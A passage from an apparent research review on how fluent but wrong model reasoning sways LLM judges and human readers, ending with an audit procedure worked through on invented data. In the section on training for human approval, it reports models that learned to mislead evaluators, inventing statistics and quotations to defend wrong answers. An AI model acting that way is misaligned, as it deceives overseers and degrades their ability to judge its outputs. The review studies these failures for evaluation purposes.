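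The edits therefore show that judges accept a chain less often when obviously irrelevant text interrupts it, and for most judges the drop is large. They are weaker evidence of how judges respond to factual errors, because none of the false statements supported the answer. In the "21 Guns" chain, the wrong album is part of the argument, and a judge might miss that kind of error even if it notices an absurd remark about the Earth's orbit.

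### Explanations that compete with an image

Automated judges often have only their own memory to check factual answers against, but *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could see the evidence. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to mislead models, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen models then rated each answer against the image on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

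The judges saw each answer either by itself, with the chain of reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written along with it, or with a short justification that the model wrote afterwards. Human raters scored a small sample of the chains for coherence, meaning whether they read as reasoning for the answer, whether or not the answer was correct. The average score was 4.67 out of 5.

The explanations mostly made the judges more lenient. On average, the chains raised the false acceptance rate from 57.6% to 71.4%, and the justifications raised it to 70.3%. Acceptance of right answers also rose, from 76.7% to 88.3% with the chains and 87.4% with the justifications. The criterion fell by 0.45 with the chains and 0.39 with the justifications, while average discrimination did not clearly change.

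Most of this effect was not visible in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points. With the chains, Gemma 3-27B's false acceptance rate rose from 59% to 68%, but its accuracy also rose, from 53% to 59%, because the gain on right answers was larger than the loss on wrong ones.

The explanations also overturned some confident verdicts. When a judge had rated a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time when shown a plausible explanation. It did so 10% of the time when shown generic text that gave no support for the answer, which suggests how often such verdicts change for other reasons.

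Cai and colleagues also tested explanations rewritten to be persuasive, but on average these misled judges no more than the ordinary ones. An explanation that isn't meant to persuade can therefore mislead a judge just as much.

Two of the fourteen judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient when given explanations. Explanations helped GPT-5.6 Luna tell right answers from wrong ones, but on a second set of images they swayed it too. All the judges ran at or near their lowest reasoning setting, so the main results may overstate the problem for judges that reason for longer. In a separate test, though, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers even when judges had to reason before giving a verdict.

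### Following a corrupted chain

Some systems pass one model's reasoning to a second model, which uses it to produce an answer. *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) tested what happens when that reasoning contains an error. Four models wrote reasoning chains for questions in mathematics, science and common sense, then rewrote them to include a mistake. Seven other models first answered the questions alone and then received the corrupted chains.

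On GSM8K, the corrupted chains overturned 49.2% of the answers that the second models had got right on their own. The figure was 40.4% on SVAMP, another set of mathematical word problems, and just under 30% on both the science and the common-sense questions.

Two people and a language model checked whether 1,000 of the corrupted chains were coherent, using the lenient rule described earlier, which allows errors. All three agreed on 925 chains and judged 698 of these, or 75.5%, to be coherent. They judged the rest incoherent, so some of the harm may have come from confusing text rather than coherent errors. Separate results for the chains that passed the check would show how much harm coherent errors did.

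The second models were also told to use the reasoning provided, so the experiment measures how often a model follows bad reasoning when instructed to use it, not how well it judges that reasoning. Some changes in the answers may also have had causes other than the inserted error. Even with the original chains, the second model's answer differed from the first model's in 18–20% of cases on the science and common-sense questions, but in only 3.4% on GSM8K. The evidence of harm is therefore much stronger on GSM8K.

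Larger models were not always harder to mislead. On GSM8K, the corrupted chains overturned 36% of Llama-3.1-70B's right answers and 27% of those of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Which model wrote the chain made a bigger difference. Chains from Phi-4-Reasoning overturned 77% of right answers, while those from DeepSeek-R1 overturned 15%. But Aggarwal and colleagues explain that DeepSeek-R1 often declined to corrupt its reasoning and returned a correct chain, so its low figure doesn't mean that its errors were easier to spot.

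### When judges are easiest to persuade

Weaker judges are generally more at risk. In the image study, explanations lowered the eight open models' rejection rate for wrong answers by about 20 percentage points on average. Four of the six proprietary models had smaller drops of 4 to 13 points, and the other two were the exceptions described above. However, whether a judge counts as weak depends on the model that wrote the reasoning, as the results with DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning show.

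A judge is considerably harder to mislead when it can check the answer independently. Tu and colleagues assembled 140 answers to problems from MATH-500, half of them correct. GPT-4o accepted one of the 70 wrong answers without seeing the reasoning and six when it saw the reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted 37 without the reasoning and 59 with it. GPT-4o could probably recognise most of the wrong answers on its own, which is much harder to do with obscure facts.

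Persuasive explanations still have some effect on judges that can answer the question themselves, which suggests that a judge may not use what it knows when assessing someone else's answer. Cai and colleagues paired 70 easy image questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly when asked directly, but persuasive explanations still raised their average false acceptance rate from 16% to 23%.

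To persuade a judge, the text must also support the particular answer. Judges became slightly stricter when Cai and colleagues gave them generic text that could accompany any image (*c* rose by 0.08), and much stricter when the text was a chain written for a different question (*c* rose by 0.95). The judges were therefore not simply rewarding the presence of an explanation. These results, together with the effect of irrelevant sentences in Tu and colleagues' experiment, suggest that wrong reasoning is most dangerous when it is fluent, stays on topic and leads to the answer under review.

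### Remedies

If only the final answer matters, the simplest remedy is to hide the reasoning from the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false acceptance rate for DeepSeek-V3.1's answers was 12% with the reasoning hidden and 63% with it shown. For Qwen3-8B's answers, however, hiding the reasoning would have raised the rate from 8% to 29%, though it would also have prevented the judge from rejecting many right answers. The evaluator therefore needs to test the same writer and judge with and without the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning is not an option for proofs, because the judge has to assess the reasoning itself.

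Changing the instructions can help judges reject wrong answers. Cai and colleagues tested five additions to the prompt on ten judges, and two worked best. Telling judges to be conservative about accepting answers increased the share of wrong answers they rejected by 25% in relative terms, and telling them to work out their own answer first increased it by 13%. On average, judges still accepted more right answers than they had without explanations.

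The effect of the conservative instruction ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B to a loss of 1.0 for InternVL3.5-8B. The instruction to answer first may have been weaker than it sounds, because the judge could output only the letter of its verdict and could not write down its own answer. Warnings that the explanation might bias the judge were less effective than either instruction.

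Warnings worked better against more specific problems. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three models judge pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, in which surface features favoured the wrong one. The models had to choose one answer from each pair, so general leniency could not affect the result.

When wrong answers cited invented authorities, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78.8% of the time. A warning about this bias raised the figure to 90.6%, and having the model critique its first verdict raised it to 84.4%. In typical failures, the critique correctly described the citation as invented and the claim as false but reported no bias in the verdict. Across seven kinds of bias, however, self-critique was more reliable, improving results for 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias.

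The evaluator has to know which bias to warn about, but self-critique can work without that information. When no bias was named, self-critique still raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on invented authorities, but only to 80.8%. Yin and colleagues tested misleading features of presentation, so their results may not apply to a long chain of reasoning whose only fault is a false premise.

Another approach makes the judge commit to its evidence before it reaches a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with five small open models that compared pairs of summaries. The judge first wrote notes on each summary with supporting quotations, then had to base its scores and verdict on those notes alone, without changing them.

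In one test, the judges saw false labels for how each summary had been produced, gave a verdict and then saw the true labels. The summaries stayed the same, but the judges changed their verdict 76–85% of the time under the ordinary procedure, compared with 5–22% with fixed notes. Fixed notes also nearly eliminated the advantage a summary gained from redundant text. Giving the judges only a list of criteria increased that advantage, perhaps because it offered more ways to justify a preference.

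These results measure whether judgments are stable, not whether they are correct. With fixed notes, the judges declared most of the equivalent summaries a tie, and a judge that often declares ties is hard to sway. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals. In a similar procedure for answers, the judge would write down its own answer and evidence before seeing the chain. The evaluator could then compare *H*, *F*, *d′* and *c* with their values under the usual procedure. DeepSeek-V3.1's chains would be a demanding test because they misled every judge that read them. None of these studies tried prompts, self-critique or fixed notes against those chains.

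## When coherent but wrong reasoning persuades people

People usually see an answer after it has passed a vote, a verifier or an automated judge, and they may have less knowledge of the subject than the judge. Researchers can measure how reasoning sways people as they do for automated judges, by comparing judgments made with and without the reasoning. But people remember answers they have already judged, so researchers have to use different people or different questions for the two conditions. This adds chance variation, which makes modest effects hard to detect in small groups.

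The best evidence is that people accept wrong reasoning when they cannot check the answer or already agree with it. The evidence is less complete for the effects of one-sided explanations, a confident tone and length. Training a model to win human approval had the largest effect, but this result comes from a single study of models that are now long out of date.

### Five kinds of explanation

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested raw reasoning traces on people who could follow an argument but probably not check it. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

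The study had five groups of 25 people. One saw only the question and the answer, one also saw DeepSeek-R1's full trace, and one saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. For the other two groups, a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote an explanation afterwards. For one group it argued that the answer was correct, and for the other it argued for and against the answer in separate passages. The last column of the table is calculated from the published acceptance rates.

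| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The results for traces don't support the abstract's claims about them. According to the abstract, traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Only two-sided explanations, it says, help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the results, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw traces judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same percentage as those who saw two-sided explanations.

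Palod and colleagues also write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their results, this share was higher in the group that saw no explanation (47.3%) than in the groups that saw traces (41.9%) or one-sided explanations (43.9%). In a footnote, they acknowledge the high figure and suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation.

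The groups are also too small to support firm conclusions in either direction. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, and the 7-point advantage of two-sided explanations on wrong answers is a difference of seven acceptances (45 out of 96 instead of 52). Even if all the judgements were independent, a difference between two groups of this size would have to be about 14 points to be significant at the 5% level, and the largest difference on wrong answers is 11 points. A study would need about 180 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points.

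The increase in accepted right answers with traces is just above the corresponding threshold of 13 points. But it is one of several comparisons, and the judgements aren't independent, because each person made eight. Half of the judgements also concerned the same four problems. Only two of those had wrong answers, so one unusually convincing error could noticeably shift a group's results. For wrong answers, the data are compatible with traces raising or lowering acceptance by as much as 14 points. The published figures show no sign that traces do harm, but the data can't rule it out.

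Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided explanations had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces, although DeepSeek-V3 wrote the explanations without seeing how DeepSeek-R1 had worked. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not, but their judgements were right less often when they found it helpful (56% compared with 67%). They gave these ratings after judging the answer, so a participant may have called a trace helpful because it led to an answer that looked right. Either way, participants' sense that they understood the model was a poor guide to whether its answer was correct.

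### When people cannot check the answer

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. In the group without explanations, those who said they immediately knew the answer judged the model's answer correctly 80.0% of the time. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time were correct 47.4% of the time, and those who said they could not solve it 46.7%, so neither did better than chance. Problem difficulty may explain some of this gap, because people may be more likely to know the answers to easy problems, and the model's answers to those problems may be easier to judge. Some of the subgroups are also very small. Among participants who said they knew the answer and saw a trace, accuracy was 63.6%, which could be as few as 7 judgements out of 11.

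An experiment that gives some people a way to check the answers provides better evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers registered their plan in advance and prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources.

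The sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. If people had just taken the links as a sign of credibility, they should have relied more on wrong answers too, so some probably used the links to check the answers. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, and saw participants look for sources to verify the details. People may do this less often in everyday use, since another study they cite found that participants rarely clicked on such links.

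*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared model explanations with a search engine as aids to fact-checking. The 80 crowdworkers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that an explanation may not be a reliable substitute for reading the retrieved passages, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

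The "21 Guns" chain, for example, gives a reader no sources to check.

### When people already agree with the conclusion

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied moral judgements, on which most readers have an opinion before they see any reasoning. They used 400 scenarios, each with a picture, a short description and a benchmark label recording whether annotators considered the conduct acceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote step-by-step reasoning about the scenarios. For each scenario, the researchers prepared one chain of reasoning with a verdict that matched the label and one with the opposite verdict.

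The researchers left some chains intact and inserted one error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail) into each of the others. Each of 800 people read a single chain and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Chain | Error reported, verdict matches label | Error reported, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No error inserted | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
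| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People reported far fewer errors when the verdict matched the label. They also agreed more with those verdicts, with an average rating of 5.9 out of 7 for intact chains and 2.5 for the opposite verdict. Because the researchers set the verdict, differences between the readers can't easily explain the gap.

The gap was nearly as large for intact chains as for flawed ones, which suggests that agreeing with a conclusion mainly makes people less inclined to report errors, rather than worse at telling flawed chains from intact ones. For invented details, discrimination (*d′*) was about 1.8 with the expected verdict and 1.4 with the opposite one, although each underlying rate comes from only about 100 people. Asking readers to look harder at conclusions they like might therefore help them catch some errors they would otherwise miss,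 but it would also produce more false alarms. Park and colleagues did not test this.

Some of the errors that participants reported in intact chains may not be false alarms. A participant who considers a verdict wrong might reasonably count it as an error in the reasoning, and on moral questions the label is only the annotators' consensus.

The study also reports that trust in the model correlated with agreement (0.82), and that people who agreed more detected fewer errors (−0.29). These correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison of verdicts, because participants looked for an error before they rated their agreement, and finding one may have lowered the rating. Park and colleagues say that their findings don't show that agreement causes people to pay less attention.

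Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. Averaged over both verdicts, people reported an error in 39% of chains with a missing step, compared with 69% of those with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should have been there. Some may also have thought the step too obvious to need stating. Six image-reading models had the same difficulty, detecting between 30% and 68% of the omissions. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the models' own chains.

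People who missed an error trusted the reasoning chain about as much as an intact one, with average ratings of 3.1 and 3.2 out of 7. Those who reported the error gave an average rating of 2.0.

The chains with invented details come closest to coherent errors, because describing an object that isn't in the picture need not contradict anything else in the text. People caught two thirds of these chains, but this is less encouraging than it may seem, because they could check the text against the picture.

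### When an explanation gives only one side

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. This is the best evidence that explanations by themselves mislead people, because the researchers controlled whether each response included one.

The coherence of the explanation mattered too. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with no explanation. But the models had produced these contradictions on their own, and three questions are too few to rule out that something else made the answers less convincing. Inserting a contradiction into some copies of the same explanation would show whether the contradiction itself reduces reliance.

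If people are misled because they hear only one side, presenting the other side should help. Palod and colleagues compare their two-sided explanations to peer review, in which a reviewer lists the strengths and weaknesses of a paper and an editor weighs them. The arguments against an answer could point the reader to a particular step to check.

Their published example shows why this may not work for someone who can't check the solution. DeepSeek-R1 had correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The passage against the answer listed mistakes a solver could make, such as misusing a symmetry property or getting the sign of one integral wrong, which would give π²/4 + 2. DeepSeek-R1 had made none of these mistakes. A model can list possible mistakes for any answer, so the list helps only a reader who can tell whether any were made.

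The results give no sign that such lists make people suspicious of everything. People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with two-sided explanations than with none, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The two-sided explanations could also be twice as long as the one-sided ones, with up to 250 words for each side, so even a clear difference between these two groups could be due to length rather than the opposing argument. A better test would match the lengths and use several hundred people.

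### Confident tone

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded, adding hedging words such as "might" and "seems" to some chains and phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" to others. People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between scenarios, confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 40%. Tone had almost no effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the model.

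These percentages average 46%, which is close to the average for all four kinds of chain (48%) and well below the average for flawed chains alone (58%), so they seem to include the intact chains. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. However, Park and colleagues found the largest effect for missing steps, so confident wording probably did hide some real errors.

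Tone can also be useful if it reflects how likely the answer is to be correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. They computed the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were correct.

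The researchers then prepared explanations that opened with low, medium or high certainty, and people's estimates changed accordingly. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the moral scenarios, by contrast, the tone was random, so it carried no information about whether the reasoning was sound. Confident wording is therefore most dangerous when it is unrelated to how likely the model is to be right.

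This remedy would do little for an error that the model makes in nearly every sample, because the matching tone would be confident.

### Length and added detail

In experiments with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, though the answers were no more accurate. The model generated each answer before its explanation, so the extra text could not have improved the answer. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and developers have since replaced the three models used, which were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. But the result concerns how people read, which probably changes more slowly than the models do.

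A classic finding in psychology may help explain why extra detail is convincing. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of one group chose the second option. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In general,

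*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*) ≤ *P*(*A*).

Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They argued that people judge probability partly by how well a description fits, and the feminist detail fits Linda better than the job does. A detail can also convince by supplying a cause. In another of their experiments, one group of forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations, and gave higher estimates. The invasion gives a reason for the break, so the longer story is easier to believe. Critics have objected that some participants may take "probable" to mean "plausible", in which case they are answering a different question and not making a mistake.

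Reasoning chains often add details in this way, as gpt-oss-20b did when it invented support for its guess of 2005. If each of three recalled details in a chain has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all three are true is only 51%. Yet the details may make the chain more believable to a reader.

The comparison with Linda is incomplete because a reader usually wants to know only whether the final answer is right, and an answer can be right even if some of the details are false. Becoming more confident in an answer after reading a detailed explanation is therefore reasonable to the extent that the model is more likely to write such an explanation for a right answer than for a wrong one. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and the model can produce an equally convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The explanation should then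 raise the reader's confidence only to 53%. If people instead react to the detail itself, they will give far too much weight to explanations from a model that can write them for almost any answer.

It would be a further problem if false outputs were typically richer in such detail than true ones. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, report something similar for dialogue. They trained a classifier on posts from the discussion site Reddit to estimate how much a text resembles a story, and applied it to replies that earlier researchers had labelled as true or false. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were higher for false replies in all three collections:

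| Collection | False replies | Truthful replies |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 |

This is only indirect evidence that false reasoning is more persuasive. Sui and colleagues did not test any readers, and short replies in a conversation differ from long chains of reasoning. People wrote the original FaithDial replies, so that result is weak evidence about language models. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false replies, the difference is only 0.017, about a tenth of the typical spread between replies. The truthful category in FaithDial also includes generic and uncooperative replies, which are unlikely to resemble stories.

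According to the abstract, false replies are also more coherent, but the published analysis relates coherence to the story score, not directly to whether a reply is false. The story score explained almost none of the variation in coherence (pseudo-R² = 0.004). The study is consistent with the idea that invented material often takes the form of a story, but it gives no reason to treat a story-like chain as probably false.

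### Training for human approval

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Collecting human ratings for every output would be too slow, so developers usually use a reward model or another automatic score instead. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training may teach the model to produce more such answers.

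Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The reading task used two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. The programming task rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how evaluators checked the programs.

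| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before / after training | Evaluators' error rate, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% / 65.1% | 42.9% / 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% / 70.2% | 40.8% / 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% / 47.9% | 31.3% / 45.7% |

Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. To compare acceptance of wrong outputs fairly, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators did not know which version they were judging, and they spent at least as much time on outputs from after training as on those from before.

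The model's wrong arguments seem to have become more coherent after training. Before training, it sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. Afterwards it argued more consistently for the wrong option and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. These observations come from reading examples. Scoring the coherence of wrong arguments before and after training would show how general the change was.

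As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a true reward, given only for choosing the right option or passing all the tests. These models became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than it had after training for approval. On the reading task, their explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "unsure". The rise in persuasive errors therefore came mainly from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning itself. The control also shows that a model can become more accurate while its explanations convince fewer people.

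The effect may be larger or smaller in other settings. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had only three minutes, so they had to depend heavily on the argument. The reading task had 35 evaluators, but the programming task had only 10, and its increase in individual error rates was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). The models have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023.

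It is also unclear whether the reading model had access to the passage. The published description of the training data lists only the question and the two options as its input. If that list is complete, the model had few ways to earn approval except by making up evidence. But evaluators found that some of its arguments quoted real fragments of the passage, so it may have had access to it.

Best-of-N can also reward approval when the verifier is a reward model trained on human preferences, and with many candidates it could favour the most convincing wrong answer. Wen and colleagues studied only training, so they did not measure whether selection also makes errors harder for people to detect. An evaluator could test this by sampling many answers to each question and asking people to judge wrong answers, some picked at random and others by the reward model. If selection makes errors more persuasive,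 people should accept a larger share of the wrong answers picked by the reward model.

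## A complete audit, with a worked example

A verifier can raise accuracy and still leave users less able to spot the errors that remain. To check for this, an evaluator has to score coherence and correctness separately on the same problems, with and without search. None of the studies described so far did all of this, but together they include most of the steps.

### The procedure

1. **Fix the question and the level of correctness.** The example below asks whether best-of-64 changes the share of errors that are coherent, and counts an output as right if its final answer matches the reference. The evaluator should also name one main comparison in advance, because four search budgets already give six pairs to compare, and one may differ by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper on software for such tests, reanalysed a ranking of nine models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours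 were not significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons.

2. **Choose problems with known answers and varied difficulty.** If the model solves nearly everything, there will be few errors to study, and if it solves almost nothing, few right answers to compare them with. A small pilot will show which problems are useful.

3. **Sample at several budgets from one pool.** The model writes 64 outputs per problem. A random one serves as the single sample, and the verifier picks the best of 4, 16 and 64. Only the selection then differs between budgets. The sampling temperature, which sets how random the outputs are, should stay the same throughout. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

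4. **Score coherence and correctness separately.** The coherence raters should not know the reference answer, the budget or the verifier's score, and they should see outputs from all budgets in random order. A different person or program should score correctness. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why shared mistakes are worse than random ones. Random errors in correctness labels only add noise to a detector's measured performance, whereas errors that share a cause with the detector's score bias it. The same applies to a judge that supplies both the coherence and the correctness labels.

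5. **Build the four-way table** for each budget. It also helps to record the first false step or premise in every coherent error. As *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out, the same wrong answer can come from different failures, which need different repairs.

6. **Test persuasion on a matched subset.** Judges or readers assess coherent errors from both budgets, along with right answers of similar length and difficulty. They see some answers with the reasoning and some without, and the evaluator computes *H*, *F*, *d′* and *c* as for automated judges. Thirty coherent errors are too few for this. If a judge accepted 15 of them, the 95% interval for its false acceptance rate would run from 33% to 67%. The unused samples in the pool can supply more single-sample errors.

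7. **Calculate uncertainty by problem.** Two outputs for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the analysis has to treat the problem as the unit.

### Two hundred problems

The following example uses invented data for 200 problems.

| | Coherent, right | Coherent, wrong | Incoherent, right | Incoherent, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 90 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Best-of-64 | 118 | 58 | 6 | 18 |

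Accuracy rises from 55% with single samples to 62% with best-of-64. The number of errors falls from 90 to 76, but the number of coherent errors nearly doubles, so their share of errors rises from 33% to 76%. Rejecting every incoherent output would catch two thirds of the errors in single samples but only a quarter of those in best-of-64.

The error rate among coherent outputs rises from 25% (30 of 120) to 33% (58 of 176), so a user can trust a coherent output less.

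To calculate how much of these changes could be due to chance, the evaluator needs each problem's result with one sample and with best-of-64. The next table gives these for the same invented data. For example, 30 problems went from an incoherent wrong output with one sample to a coherent wrong output with best-of-64.

| One sample | Best-of-64: coherent, right | Coherent, wrong | Incoherent, right | Incoherent, wrong |
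|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, right | 77 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Coherent, wrong | 13 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Incoherent, right | 14 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Incoherent, wrong | 14 | 30 | 1 | 15 |

### Intervals

For a single proportion *p* out of *n* outputs, the Wilson interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend it over the more familiar *p* ± 1.96 standard errors when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the familiar intervals, which should have contained the true value 95% of the time, did so only 92.5% of the time. The two methods nearly agree on the main figures here, but they differ for small groups. Of the 24 incoherent outputs from best-of-64, 6 were right, which gives 8–42% by the familiar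 method and 12–45% by Wilson's.

| | One sample | Best-of-64 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% (48–62) | 62% (55–68) | +7 (1 to 13) |
| Coherent share of errors | 33% (24–44) | 76% (66–84) | +43 (31 to 55) |
| Error rate among coherent outputs | 25% (18–33) | 33% (26–40) | +8 (−1 to 17) |

The intervals in the last column come from comparing the two budgets problem by problem. For accuracy, 28 problems went from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, which gives the difference a standard error of 3.2 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and offers a rule of thumb for this standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 3.5 points here. Treating the two sets of outputs as independent would give an interval from −3 to 17 points, and the gain in accuracy might look like chance.

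The standard error for the error rate among coherent outputs is harder to calculate, because the number of coherent outputs also changes. Let *R* be that error rate at one budget and *C* the share of outputs that are coherent. A problem contributes (1 − *R*)/*C* if its output is coherent and wrong, −*R*/*C* if it is coherent and right, and 0 if it is incoherent. Subtracting each problem's contribution at one sample from its contribution at best-of-64 gives 200 differences with a standard deviation of 0.63. Dividing by √200 gives a standard error of 4.5 points for the change. A bootstrap should give nearly the same answer. It draws 200 problems at random with replacement, keeps both outputs for each, recalculates the change, and repeats this several thousand times.

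The interval for this last change includes both zero and a rise of 17 points, so the audit has not established whether coherent outputs became less reliable or stayed equally reliable. The change in the coherent share of errors is much clearer.

### How many problems would be enough

For an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the 5% level, two independent groups each need about

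*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

outputs. With 25% and 33%, this comes to about 500 coherent outputs per arm. Only 60% of the single samples were coherent, so getting 500 of them would take more than 800 problems.

This estimate is conservative, because best-of-64 would then produce over 700 coherent outputs and the formula doesn't account for the pairing. With both taken into account, about 490 problems would be enough if they behaved like the 200 in the example. But the change observed in a small audit is an unreliable basis for planning a larger one. The evaluator should instead choose the smallest change worth detecting. Halving that change roughly quadruples the number of problems needed.

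Grading more outputs per problem also helps. In an example with 198 questions and plausible assumptions, Miller calculates that using ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang found that random variation between answers to the same question usually adds more noise to such comparisons than the choice of questions, so averaging over answers can help a lot. In this audit, the single-sample arm can use other outputs from the pool, which need only grading, but a second result for best-of-64 would require another 64 samples. The problem remains the unit of analysis however many outputs the evaluator grades. When Miller accounted for questions that shared a passage in a reading benchmark, the standard error tripled.

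### Why one number hides the change

A common summary is the correlation between coherence and correctness. In the example, it falls from 0.49 to 0.28 but stays positive, so one could truthfully report that coherent outputs are right more often than incoherent ones at both budgets. But the correlation doesn't show what share of errors are coherent. A different system with 49 coherent right outputs, 10 coherent wrong, 75 incoherent right and 66 incoherent wrong would have the same accuracy as best-of-64 (62%) and the same correlation (0.28), but only 13% of its errors would be coherent, compared with 76% for best-of-64.

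Averaging coherence and accuracy is worse, because it makes the change look like plain progress. Coherence rises from 60% to 88% of outputs and accuracy from 55% to 62%, so their average rises from 57.5% to 75%. Coherent errors raise the coherence rate, so they count in the system's favour.

### Controls

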